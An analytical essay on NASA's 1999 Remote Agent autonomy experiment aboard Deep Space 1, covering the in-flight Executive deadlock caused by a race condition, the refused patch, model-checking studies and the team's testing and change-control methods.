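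The project skipped a 12-hour run that would have used a plan made on the ground and included a simulated sensor failure. As a result, the first plan Remote Agent carried out in space was one it had generated itself.

### The Planner's unexpected search

On the morning of Monday 17 May the operators handed over control with a single command, RX2DYX01. Telemetry confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time that the two-day scenario had started, and the Planner began work on its first plan. The team soon saw the Planner backtracking much more than it had in a ground test the day before, under conditions they believed were practically identical.

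This was worrying because most of the Planner problems late in ground testing had been searches that ran out of time. But the Planner finished, and its plan was correct. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets for the navigation software. The probe's version differed from the one on the test computer, so the Planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

Bernard and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, since the Planner handled a last-minute change in its goals. But the mismatch also meant that the final rehearsal had used the wrong data, and nobody knew until the flight was under way. If the onboard file had produced one of the combinations of turn times and picture windows that had made the Planner fail in testing, the rehearsal would not have revealed the problem.

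The rest of Monday went as planned. Remote Agent replanned around the simulated camera fault, photographed all its asteroid targets, turned the probe to its thrusting direction and started the ion engine.

### The missing shutdown

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, 20 hours into the run, the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The Executive had stopped issuing commands during the thrusting because two of its threads, parts of the program that run concurrently, were each waiting for the other. Other parts of Remote Agent were still working, the hardware was healthy, and Remote Agent's telemetry looked healthy apart from the blocked plan.

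The operators first judged that the probe was safe, which gave them time to investigate. If it had been at risk, they could have disabled Remote Agent with one command, but they would have lost the stalled program as evidence.

The engine was still running, although the project had wanted only about 12 hours of thrusting to keep the probe on course for the asteroid. Rayman reported that Remote Agent had issued a backup shutoff command when it turned the engine on, and that this command eventually stopped the engine. The command could take effect even if the Executive was not working.

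The operators left Remote Agent running and sent it several commands requesting information. Rayman explained that they did not want to risk compromising the diagnosis, since the mission's purpose was to test new technologies. He thought it fortunate that they had waited, because some of the replies contained clues to the cause.

Ron Garret, who designed the language JPL's programmers used to write the Executive, described these exchanges to the podcaster Adam Gordon Bell in *LISP in Space*. Remote Agent was written largely in Lisp and included an interactive prompt that could run an instruction and return the result while the rest of the program kept going. The team first asked for a list of every running process and what each was waiting for. According to Garret, the list made the problem obvious almost at once, because one process was waiting for something that should already have happened.

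To question the probe, the team first argued in a conference room until they agreed on a batch of commands. Several layers of management then signed off on it, and a trained operator entered it at a console. The signal took about 13.5 minutes to reach the probe and return. The operators ended the run a little over nine hours after they noticed the stall, enough time for about 40 round trips. They sent only "several" commands, so deliberation and review probably took up much more of the day than the signal delay did.

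The operators sent their queries through the Executive, the component that had stalled. Bernard and colleagues say the operators used its ability to handle low-level commands, which evidently still worked although the plan was blocked. If the whole Executive had frozen, the disable command would still have worked, but the operators would have lost their best source of information about the fault.

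JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the software more credit, claiming that Remote Agent could diagnose "its own problems" and had supplied all the clues to the error. The software did supply the data, but people noticed the stall, chose the questions and interpreted the answers. Livingstone used a model of the spacecraft's hardware to diagnose hardware faults, and none of the accounts describes it detecting the fault in the Executive.

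Once they had the diagnostic data, the operators stopped the experiment. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reproduces a JPL status report, puts the halt command at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday. By then Remote Agent had met an estimated 70% of its test objectives. JPL's later figure of 29 hours for the first run covers the time from its start to this command. The Executive was stalled for at least the last nine of those hours, so Remote Agent actively commanded the probe for at most 20 hours.

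### A refused patch and a new scenario

The developers had identified the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and quickly wrote a patch. In about ten hours overnight, they designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives and tested it together with the patch. Their test computer had a flight processor, but the spacecraft hardware was simulated. They presented the patch and the scenario to the project on Wednesday.

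The project accepted the scenario but refused to send up the patch, saying the team had not tested it enough. In his log that evening, Rayman wrote that there was "insufficient time to fix the bug" and continue that week. The two explanations are compatible, since a fix had been coded but there was no time to test it properly.

The operators had already seen that when the fault occurred, the Executive stopped, but the probe stayed healthy and they could end the run from the ground. They had much less evidence about what the patched program might do, so flying the software with its known fault was arguably the less risky choice. Another stall would mainly have used up test time, and the developers prepared and tested a contingency procedure that would let them meet most of the objectives even if the software stalled again.

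The team also thought a second stall very unlikely, because the error had never appeared on the ground. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers at NASA's Ames Research Center, put the number of ground runs at about 3,000. If each run had the same independent chance *p* of stalling, the chance of getting through all 3,000 without a stall would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

For *p* = 0.001 this is about 5%, so a record of 3,000 clean runs suggests that the true rate was no higher than roughly one in a thousand. But by the same calculation, a stall on the first flight run was very unlikely, and it happened anyway. Either the team had been unlucky or the timing on the spacecraft differed from that on the ground. If the timing differed, the ground runs were of little use in estimating the risk on Friday. The limited consequences of a stall were therefore a better reason to go ahead than its supposed rarity.

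Bernard and colleagues found it remarkable that the project so readily accepted a scenario only a day old, though not surprising that it turned down the patch. They take the quick acceptance as evidence of the project's confidence in Remote Agent. The project was willing to let the software pursue new goals at short notice, but a second run had already been under consideration. On Monday evening, before anything had gone wrong, Rayman had written that a brief second experiment would follow later in the week if all went well.

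Because Remote Agent was commanded by goals, the operators could give it different work without changing its code. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, said in JPL's release that without onboard planning the ground team would have needed days to make a new plan. He had an interest in the comparison, but the overnight redesign supports his claim.

### The second run and the lost message

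The six-hour scenario began on the morning of Friday 21 May, with the timing error still in the program. The scenario included three simulated faults. Remote Agent restored an electronics unit by reactivating it. When a sensor appeared to fail, it correctly traced the fault to the sensor and not the device being measured. When a thruster stuck closed, it switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster. The scenario also required back-to-back planning, with the next plan ready when the current one ran out.

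The stall did not recur, but another problem occurred when Remote Agent began to start the ion engine. The engine carried out a preparatory command correctly, and the flight software should then have sent Remote Agent a new value confirming the change. That value was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program that relayed messages to Remote Agent. Without the confirmation, Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, left the engine alone and continued with the rest of its plan.

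Rayman described this as correct behaviour, and so did Nayak and colleagues, who wrote before the investigation had finished. Stopping was the right response to a missing confirmation, but Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was now wrong, as Bernard and colleagues acknowledge in their later report. They never determined why the message was lost.

The developers knew beforehand that Remote Agent was vulnerable to this kind of loss. If the flight software had resent its current values at regular intervals, a later message would have corrected the error. But they had decided this was beyond the scope of the experiment, so one missing message could leave a wrong estimate in place indefinitely.

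The discrepancy on Friday was harmless because the engine was left unused. A different lost message could have caused more trouble. For example, if the engine had started while Remote Agent still listed it as off, Remote Agent could have taken pictures during thrusting, which its own rules prohibited. Livingstone could not protect against this by itself, because it searched for a state consistent with the readings it had received.

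### What 100% of the objectives covered

The 100% that Bernard and colleagues report for the two runs together refers to a formal list. The project required a list of objectives for each of its 12 technologies, and Remote Agent's consisted of capabilities to demonstrate. The version in Nayak and colleagues has 13 entries, divided among the three components:

| Component | Capabilities to demonstrate |
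|---|---|
| Planner | Generate plans on board; reject low-priority goals that it could not achieve; replan after a failure; generate back-to-back plans; allow the ground to change goals |
| Executive | Accept low-level commands; start onboard planning; execute plans made on board and on the ground; recognise and respond to a failed plan; maintain required conditions despite faults |
| Livingstone | Confirm that commands had been carried out; detect, isolate and recover from failures; accept corrections to its state estimate from the ground |

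A list like this records whether the software did each thing, but not how reliably. It also doesn't require a scenario to run to completion. The two-day scenario ended after 29 hours with a stalled Executive, but the figure still reached 100% because Friday's run demonstrated the remaining capabilities.

Friday's plan included thrusting, but the lost message prevented it. Rayman explained that this did not affect the score, because Remote Agent had already activated the engine on the first run. On that run, however, the Executive stalled before it could command the planned shutdown. Remote Agent therefore never completed a period of thrusting as planned, although using the engine was one of its two goals.

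### Did the team repair the program in flight?

A more dramatic version of these events has circulated among programmers. In *Lisping at JPL* (2002), an essay about the use of Lisp at the laboratory, Garret wrote that during Remote Agent's two days in control "we were able to debug and fix a race condition", meaning this kind of timing error. A blog post, *Very Remote Debugging*, repeats his account and describes the team fixing the running code so that the experiments could finish.

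Garret made a narrower claim to Bell, saying that the team sent Remote Agent the event that the stuck process was waiting for, which let it continue through the scenario. This would not have corrected the underlying error, so the program could have stalled again later.

Records from that week indicate that no one repaired the code, despite a claim to the contrary. Rayman wrote on Wednesday that the bug would remain for the next test, and on Sunday that it would be easy to correct in future. Bernard and colleagues say the project declined to send up the patch.

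The operators may have briefly freed the stuck process on Tuesday afternoon, a possibility that is harder to rule out. They could have sent the command, and Rayman wrote only that they gathered information *before* doing anything that might change the program's state. But no official account mentions an attempt, and the scenario cannot have continued to its end, because the operators halted it that afternoon with about 30% of the objectives still to meet.

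Garret told Bell that his memory of the details was "fairly fuzzy", and his figures for the distance support this. The last column below gives the round-trip time at the speed of light for each distance.

| Account | Distance | Stated round trip | Calculated round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayman, 19 May 1999 | 122 million km (76 million miles) | Over 13.5 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Garret's 2002 essay | 100 million miles | Not given in the passage on the bug | 17.9 minutes |
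| Garret's 2012 talk | 60 million miles | 45 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Garret's interview with Bell | 150 million miles | One hour | 26.8 minutes |

Garret's talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), gives a distance close to the "more than 60,000,000 miles" that NASA gave when the software won an award, but its 45-minute delay is about four times too long for that distance. The approval process can't explain the hour he gave Bell either, because he described it as half an hour for the signal to go out and half an hour to come back.

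Despite these errors, his account of asking for a list of waiting processes fits Rayman's log, written the day after, and explains how the team found the cause so quickly. On whether the run continued, though, the contemporary records are much stronger evidence than his memory. The contingency procedure for Friday may also have contributed to the confusion. The team had prepared a way to carry on after another stall, and years later he could easily have mistaken that plan for what happened.

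## What was the race condition, and why did testing miss it?

The stall of 18 May came from a gap between two steps in the Executive's plan-running code. A task first checked whether a signal it needed had arrived and, if it hadn't, began waiting for it. If the signal arrived between the check and the wait, the task missed it and waited for a signal that had already come.

This was a race condition, an error that occurs only when concurrent parts of a program run in certain orders. Remote Agent's tasks shared one processor, and a scheduler switched between them, so their order could vary between runs even with the same goals and data. In flight, the race condition caused a deadlock, in which two tasks each waited for the other.

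### A test and a wait

Havelund and colleagues published the faulty code, about ten lines of Lisp, with the names changed for confidentiality. The two tasks coordinated through "events", which one task could wait for and another could signal. A signal restarted any task that was waiting at that moment, but had no effect on a task that started waiting afterwards.

The programmer had anticipated part of this problem. Each event had a counter that went up with every signal, and a task kept a copy of the last count it had read. If the two numbers differed, a signal had come in while the task was busy, and the task skipped the wait. In plain words, the loop was:

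```
repeat forever:
    if the event 1 counter equals the stored copy    (test)
        wait for event 1                             (wait)
    store a new copy of the event 1 counter
    do some work
    signal event 2
```

The counter handled signals that arrived during the work, but not a signal that arrived between the check and the start of the wait.

Havelund and colleagues print only this task. They describe the other as producing event 1 and depending on event 2, so its loop in the table below is an assumed mirror image of this one. The counts are invented. At the start, the event 1 counter is at 7 and the event 2 counter is at 4. Both tasks have up-to-date copies, and task B is in the middle of its work.

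| Step | Task A | Task B | Event 1 counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares its copy (7) with the event 1 counter (7) and finds no new signal | Working | 7 |
| 2 | Stops before starting to wait, because the scheduler switches to task B | Finishes its work | 7 |
| 3 | Stopped | Signals event 1, but no task is waiting for it | 8 |
| 4 | Stopped | Compares its copy (4) with the event 2 counter (4) and finds no new signal | 8 |
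| 5 | Stopped | Starts waiting for event 2 | 8 |
| 6 | Resumes and starts waiting for event 1 | Waiting | 8 |

Task A will not signal event 2 until it receives event 1, and task B will not signal event 1 until it receives event 2, so neither can continue. Slightly different timing would have avoided this. If task A had made its comparison after step 3, it would have found 8 instead of 7 and skipped the wait. If it had started waiting before step 3, the signal would have restarted it.

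The deadlock involved only these two tasks, which is why the rest of Remote Agent looked healthy while the plan stood still.

### Closing the gap

Nayak and colleagues identified the cause of the stall as a missing critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt to run a competing task. Putting the test and the wait in a single critical section fixes the problem because steps 2 to 5 of the table can no longer come between steps 1 and 6. Task B's signal then arrives either before the test, so the counts differ and task A carries on, or after the wait has begun, so the signal restarts task A.

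The critical section has to end at the moment the waiting starts. Otherwise task B could never run to send the signal. Java's wait operation, for example, starts the wait and lets other tasks in as a single step.

Protecting each operation separately does not prevent the deadlock. When Havelund and colleagues rewrote the faulty code in Java, "wait" and "signal" were each protected from interruption, but the code compared the counts before entering the protected part, so the model still deadlocked.

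### Hundreds of hours without a stall

The error never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight test bed. Some invented numbers show how a program can pass through such a gap many times without harm. Suppose the gap lasts *g* seconds, the scheduler switches tasks *f* times a second at random moments, and *q* is the chance that task B sends its signal before task A resumes. The chance of losing a signal on each pass is then roughly

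*p* = *g* × *f* × *q*.

With a gap of 20 microseconds, ten switches a second and a *q* of 1 in 20, that comes to one in 100,000.

A clean record also puts a limit on the failure rate, as in the earlier estimate of one in a thousand from 3,000 ground runs. In general, the largest failure rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would still all pass 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

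*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

For illustration, treat the 300 hours on the test bed as 300 independent trials of an hour each. The limit is then 1% per hour, which is not very reassuring for a long run. At that rate, the chance of at least one stall in 20 hours is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

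and in 48 hours it is 38%. So even under ideal assumptions, 300 clean hours could not have ruled out a substantial chance of a stall during the two-day scenario. Bringing the limit down to 1% for the whole scenario would have taken about 300 clean runs of the full two days. Nayak and colleagues could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test beds, so at that pace 300 would have taken more than two years.

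The 3,000 ground runs give a much lower limit, but only if the runs were independent and the flight was another trial of the same kind. Both assumptions are doubtful. Testers often repeated the same scenarios on the same simulators. If a hundred runs put the tasks in nearly the same order, they test rare orders little better than one run does.

The flight also differed from the ground runs in ways that affect timing. Havelund and colleagues point out that testers had no control over the scheduling, which is highly sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. Changes to the software could also alter the scheduling. Lisp had originally relied on a frequent external wake-up call to switch between tasks, but this conflicted with the design of the flight software. According to Nayak and colleagues, the developers had to rework task switching to use a less frequent call. Their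 faster simulators also skipped long idle periods, a technique they called "warping". In the published code, the wait sits inside a wrapper named `warp-safe`, apparently for use with warping.

Differences like these change *f* and *q* in the formula above, possibly by a lot. For example, if the same clock tick tended to start task A's test and task B's signal, the two would coincide far more often than they would with random timing. None of the published accounts establishes which difference, if any, caused the stall.

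Concurrent software can execute in different orders on the same inputs, so a scenario that passed once may fail later even if the program and data haven't changed. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence for concurrent software than for a program that does one thing at a time. Pecheur uses Remote Agent to illustrate this in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*.

NASA software had had this trouble before Remote Agent. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, describes mysterious resets that lost science data on Mars Pathfinder in July 1997. A high-priority process that managed the data bus sometimes had to wait for a low-priority weather process to finish. If the communications process started running at that moment, it delayed both for so long that a watchdog timer reset the system. To save processor time, an engineer had left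 out the standard protection against this. Reviewers later judged that testers could not have found the problem by checking inputs and outputs alone.

Lowry and Pecheur both warn that a backup computer running the same program gives little protection against software errors, because it has the same flaw. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup units failed on the same calculation. A backup can help more with a race condition, because the failure depends on timing. A second copy of the Executive with slightly different timing would probably have got past the gap, though it would still have contained the error.

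### The same error, two years earlier

Model checking, a method that covers rare timings, had already found this type of error in the Executive. It automatically explores every reachable state of a simplified program to find violations of a stated property. The checker begins with the program's starting state, works out every state that could come next, including those that follow from a switch between tasks, and repeats this for each new state. It records the states it has visited so that it does not explore them again. If it reaches a violation, it prints the steps that led there.

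For the two tasks in the table, this is a small job. Suppose each loop has five positions where a task can be, and each counter and stored copy can only be 0, 1 or 2. There are then at most

5² × 3⁴ = 2,025

states, and a computer can examine all of them, including the deadlock, however unlikely it is in practice. But the number grows exponentially. Ten such tasks have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of positions before anyone counts the variables. According to Pecheur, the tools of the time could handle several million states, so people had to simplify real programs first.

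In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at Ames checked part of the Executive's core services with the model checker SPIN. As Havelund and colleagues describe it, they reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in SPIN's input language. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks over six weeks, and the verification took about one more. SPIN usually took between half a second and 20 seconds to explore a model, with 3,000 to 200,000 states.

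The researchers checked two properties of the locks that tasks placed on spacecraft conditions, such as the camera being on. The first was that a task always releases its locks before it ends. The second was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. In the notation that SPIN accepts, the second property is

□ (property broken → ◇ tasks informed),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Rare timings cannot escape a property like this, because it has to hold for every order in which the tasks might run.

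The study found five errors. One broke the first property and three broke the second. The fifth was a piece of code that harmlessly ran twice, although the paper's abstract counts all five as concurrency errors. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release itself. A task interrupted during the release ended with its lock still in place, which broke the first property.

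One of the errors in the second property had the same structure as the flight error. A monitoring process compared the locks with the spacecraft's inferred state, checked two event counters, and waited if neither had changed. If a change came between the check and the wait, the process missed it. The consequences were milder than in flight because the next change of any kind would restart the process. Until then, however, tasks could continue with a camera that had lost power, for example. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section.

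According to Havelund and colleagues, the Executive's programmers thought the study had found errors they would probably have missed otherwise. The flight error still occurred because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended, in a part of the Executive that the researchers never checked. The researchers were evaluating model checking and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole program.

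### A weekend with the source code

Most of the researchers' work in 1997 had gone into translating and simplifying the program by hand, so they had since built Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's language automatically. After the stall, on the morning of Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent developers gave them the Executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it.

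The researchers ran this as a "clean room" experiment, with no contact with the people who had diagnosed the fault. They wanted to finish before the developers returned from JPL on Monday. One group read through the code and extracted roughly 700 lines that looked questionable. On Saturday afternoon it gave these to a second group, explaining the data structures but not which lines it suspected. The second group spent most of its time trying to understand the code. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so somebody had to rewrite the suspicious part in Java by hand, which took about two hours. On Sunday morning Java PathFinder reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

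This was fast, but the researchers had a lot of help. They knew that the program contained an error and had heard that it involved "handshaking" between a Planner process and an Executive process. (The developers' own account puts both threads in the Executive.) More importantly, members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, so the second group had some idea what to look for. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly helped to narrow the search. At the 1997 pace of about 250 lines per person-week, even the 700 extracted lines would have taken nearly three person-weeks to model.

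The weekend therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a specific suspicion and produce the exact steps to failure. It is weak evidence that the group could have found the error before the flight, when nobody would have known which 700 lines to extract. The 1997 study is better evidence for model checking, because the researchers found the flaw without first seeing a failure.

If someone had searched the newer code for other places where a task compared a counter and then waited, they might well have found the flight error without any modelling. The 1997 error reports described this pattern precisely, and people who remembered it spotted it again within a weekend of reading.

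### Was the language proved safe?

Garret told Bell that he had designed the Executive's programming language, ESL, so that its structure would rule out race conditions and deadlocks, and that the team had "a formal proof" of this. By his account, the proof assumed that programmers would use only ESL's own constructs. A programmer Garret had hired could not get the necessary behaviour from those constructs and called a lower-level Lisp function instead. Garret blamed himself for not making the restriction clear.

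The published code gives this explanation some support, because it reads the counter as `esl::event-count`. In Lisp, a double colon is needed to reach a package's internal names, while a single colon is enough for its public ones. Whoever wrote the loop therefore probably bypassed ESL's public constructs to read the counter. This evidence is not conclusive, since a double colon also works with public names and the researchers had altered the code for publication.

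The claim of a proof is much harder to support. The formal analysis on record is the 1997 study, which examined some of the Executive's core services and found them faulty. Havelund and colleagues thank ESL's developer, Erann Gat (the name Garret used at the time), for responding to their error reports. Perhaps a corrected model later passed the checks, and Garret remembered that as a proof. But such a result would have covered only two properties and a small number of tasks. It would also have applied to a hand-made simplification that the researchers had not proved to preserve every error in the original.

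A guarantee about every program that could be written in ESL would have required a method other than model checking. Pecheur explains that model checkers can verify only systems of limited size, because they do not reason by induction. Theorem provers can reason by induction, but they take a lot of skilled human effort, and neither Garret nor Havelund and colleagues mention using one on ESL.

ESL's constructs probably also could not have ruled out deadlock in general. The wait and signal operations in the faulty loop appear to be ordinary parts of the language, and two tasks that each wait for the other's signal before sending their own will always deadlock, even if neither calls a forbidden function. Any guarantees from the analysis also depended on programmers keeping to the rules, because ESL was a set of extensions to Lisp and left all of ordinary Lisp available to them.

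## What persuaded the Deep Space 1 team to let Remote Agent fly?

NASA originally meant Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission. Its role later shrank to an experiment of a few days, and the developers still had to persuade the project to allow that.

Bernard and colleagues divide the work into three phases. Between May and November 1995, spacecraft engineers and AI researchers built a prototype for $500,000. It earned Remote Agent a place in the probe's flight software, and the developers spent the next 16 months on the flight software team, at a cost of $4.5 million. In March 1997, the project overhauled the software, adopted Mars Pathfinder's flight software as the new basis and cut Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. The experiment cost another $3 million, bringing the total to $8 million, more than 60% of which NASA had spent before the cut.

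Garret told Bell the problems were more managerial than technical. Four teams from three institutions had to combine their work, and "nobody was really in charge of designing and integrating the final system." One component, written in C, kept crashing early on. Each crash wasted about ten minutes, and a couple of dozen crashes a day added up to around four hours. Bell attributes the downgrade to these integration delays. Garret was a committed Lisp programmer, so he was not a neutral judge of the C component, but he also blamed himself. He had been blunt with the veterans who ran spacecraft, and they didn't want him around.

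After the cut, the project told the developers to minimize contact with the flight team. The developers delivered the Remote Agent Experiment Manager in December 1997 and had no other significant contact with the team until February 1999, three months before the flight, so most of the people who would have to work with the software had little chance to get used to it.

### What a sceptical manager wanted to know

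In August 1997 the developers asked David Lehman, the Deep Space 1 project manager, how they could convince the manager of a future science mission to use Remote Agent. Lehman replied with the questions such a manager would ask, and Bernard and colleagues answered them after the flight.

Some questions were easy to answer. The developers were asked how Remote Agent would make a manager's life easier, and they said it could lower operating costs and reduce the time a mission needed on NASA's antennas. When asked whether the technology was new, they said each component used methods with a long history, but combining them and using them on a spacecraft were new.

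Lehman's question about late requirements was harder to answer. Flight software programmers are the last to learn what a spacecraft needs, which wastes early work and raises costs. Remote Agent would presumably make this worse, because somebody also had to encode how the hardware worked and how people wanted to operate it. The developers replied that their models were abstract enough to survive most late changes. The records partly support this. The Executive and Livingstone models did not change for a year and a half after April 1997, but about 45% of the Planner's problem reports concerned its model. Bernard and colleagues say that the Planner's model changed in that period only to make the search more efficient, not because anyone had learned something new about the spacecraft. A manager might still object to paying for the retesting.

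Lehman also pointed out that flight software was already hard to test and that adding Remote Agent should make it harder. The developers largely conceded this, writing that more parameters and interactions made it harder to guarantee that the software would work in all circumstances. But they argued that they could test it in layers and do most of the testing on cheap computers.

### From workstations to flight spares

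The most realistic test beds ran no faster than real time, and the developers had to share them with the rest of the project. They therefore tested a wide range of situations on the simplest test beds and kept the realistic ones mainly for the scenarios they expected to fly.

| Test bed | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Ordinary processors and simple simulators | About 269 Planner tests, repeated for six releases |
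| Babybed and Radbed | Simple simulators, with a flight processor on the Radbed only | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor and the project's own simulators | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware and simulators | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware and simulators | 2, on the final release |

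Four engineers did all this half-time over six months, which is about one person-year of work.

The testing approach relied on Remote Agent's fixed interface with the flight software. Remote Agent could receive the same range of responses on every test bed, and only their realism improved. If Livingstone correctly diagnosed a stuck valve on the Babybed, it should do so on the spacecraft. This reasoning works well for diagnosis and planning, but poorly for anything that depends on timing, such as the stall in flight.

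Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe how the team chose the Planner's tests. Twenty parameters defined a case, including the plan's start time, the state of the camera and the length of turns. With just three values for each, there would be

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

combinations. The testers instead chose cases so that every *pair* of values occurred together at least once. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number of cases this takes is proportional to

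(*v* / 2) log₂ *k*,

so it grows very slowly as parameters are added. A separate set of cases changed one parameter at a time from a case that was known to work, which made the cause of a failure much easier to find.

One program checked whether the Planner had produced a plan in time. Another checked the plan against requirements written in formal logic, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. Smith and colleagues count 289 test cases. Running them took about half a day of work, but the whole test cycle took nearly six work-weeks. About half of that time went to updating and debugging the tests after software changes, and much of the rest to working out why the Planner had failed.

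Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. The Planner accounted for 233, the Executive for 100 and Livingstone for 85, and the rest concerned things like the simulators and communication between components. The true number of bugs was higher, because developers often fixed bugs without reporting them. Nayak and colleagues mention more than 800 in six months.

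A long list of bugs could mean either thorough testing or poor software. The trend is more informative, and it was not reassuring. The team filed 91 reports in the last four months, about 23 a month, the same as the average over the whole two years. Remote Agent had only recently started running with the real flight software, so it was still encountering new conditions shortly before the experiment.

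Smith and colleagues say the tests gave the flight managers enough confidence to approve the experiment. They also say they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability" and that the tests probably left gaps.

### 172,800 possible times to replan

Testing every pair of values can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once. The planning problem described earlier was one of these, and the developers found it by luck while integrating the software. By then they were also compressing the six-day scenario into two days and had no time to rebuild the whole test suite, so they concentrated on the variation they considered most important, the time at which a fault might force the Planner to make a new plan.

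A replan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. Each plan took roughly an hour on the flight processor, so trying every start time would have taken almost 20 years.

The developers instead looked for "boundary times", at which the structure of the plan would change. In the earlier example with invented numbers, starting the engine and turning to the first asteroid takes 100 minutes, so the boundary is 100 minutes before the picture window. Plans that start 150 and 110 minutes before the window both have room for an engine run first. They have the same activities in the same order, with different amounts of spare time, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. A plan that starts 90 minutes before the window has to leave the engine run until later.

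Using their knowledge of the Planner's model, the developers found 25 such boundaries by hand. They tested 88 start times at, near or between them, or about one for every 2,000 possible times. (Bernard and colleagues overstate the saving as more than four orders of magnitude.) The tests exposed two new bugs. They also showed that the Planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all start times, or

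0.005 × 172,800 = 864 seconds,

which is a little over 14 minutes in two days.

The 0.5% is a share of the time, not of the tests, because 0.5% of 88 is less than one test. The developers must have used the few cases they ran to work out how long each bad stretch lasted. That is reasonable if the Planner behaves much the same between boundaries, but they could have missed a boundary and, with it, another bad stretch.

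They had already designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations as far as possible. For the 14 minutes in which those combinations could still occur, they wrote contingency procedures so that the experiment could continue even if the Planner failed. Without a new plan, the probe would have stayed in Remote Agent's standby mode, where Smith and colleagues say it could remain indefinitely without harm. The failure could happen only if a serious fault forced a replan and the new plan was due to start in those 14 minutes. If such a fault struck at random, the chance of that was about one in 200. The risk was small on a quiet cruise, but it would have been much bigger during an orbit insertion, when a spacecraft can't simply wait.

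### Leaving known bugs alone

Throughout 1998, the developers looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, anyone who wanted to fix one had to present the exact lines of code to a change control board of senior Remote Agent staff, who voted on the change. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project also set up its own board.

The developers' board received 66 requests and rejected 18 of them, or 27%. It became much stricter over time:

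| Requests | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Last 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Last 10 | 6 | 60% |

Rejecting a fix for a known bug can look careless, but it was often the safer choice. Suppose the bug has a probability *b* of spoiling the flight, and the fix has a probability *n* of introducing a new fault that would spoil it. If the two failures would be equally bad, the fix is worth making only when

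*n* < *b*.

Retesting reduces *n*, but the team could run only ten Hotbench tests in four weeks, so it had less and less time to retest. The team could also reduce *b* without changing any code, by choosing a scenario that avoided the conditions that triggered the bug. For example, suppose a bug has a 5% chance of appearing when the probe has to photograph many asteroids in one window, and asking for fewer reduces this to 0.1%. Asking for fewer is then safer than a fix with even a 1% chance of breaking something else.

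In some cases the developers wrote a flight rule to prevent the situation instead of changing one of the models. Remote Agent was supposed to apply such rules itself as it planned, but people had to apply a few of them.

The project reasoned similarly when it refused the patch after the stall in flight. JPL later said that analysis had shown it was safe to continue without fixing the error. But restricting the scenario only helps with bugs already found, and nobody knew about this one before 18 May.

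### A second Planner and some simple displays

The spacecraft team was less comfortable with the Planner than with Remote Agent's other two components, so the developers ran an identical copy on the ground. The ground Planner took its starting conditions from telemetry and was connected to the Papabed, whose copies of the navigation and attitude-control software could supply asteroid targets and turn times. Staff who had never worked with a planning program could see in advance what the onboard Planner was likely to do.

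The developers also produced a file of predicted events, which listed the high-level actions Remote Agent was expected to take and the low-level commands it would issue to carry them out. Because the plans were flexible, operators could not know the exact times, but they could use the file to schedule the right specialists to be at their consoles.

A display called PS Graph plotted how far the Planner had got with its decisions against the number of steps it had taken. A search that never backtracked produced a straight diagonal line, while one that kept returning to the same depth was probably thrashing and unlikely to finish in time. Bernard and colleagues were surprised by how useful such a simple graph was. On the first day of the flight, the graph showed them backtracking that the ground copy, working from different asteroid targets, had not predicted.

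A display called Stanley showed a diagram of the spacecraft's hardware components. Healthy components were blue if they were off and green if they were on. Failures were yellow if recoverable, purple if partial and red if permanent. Operators could click on a component to see its history. The telemetry carried only part of Livingstone's estimate of the spacecraft's state, so a copy of Livingstone on the ground computed the rest.

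Not all the tools worked so well. ExecView, which showed the progress of each planned activity, could not handle missing telemetry and sometimes showed the wrong status during the flight. The developers had built most of the tools late and concluded that only those with the most obvious displays had been very useful.

Before the flight, the operators practised with the tools in two dress rehearsals, in which Remote Agent ran on the Hotbench and sent its data to mission control. One covered the procedures for starting the software and the first several hours of the 12-hour scenario. The other covered the whole two-day scenario, and the operators watched the key events and took breaks in between.

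### Trust in the Planner or in the off switch?

The developers took the decision to skip the 12-hour run as a sign of trust, but the project was also short of time. A manager with serious doubts about the Planner could have made the same choice if a failure would have had only minor consequences.

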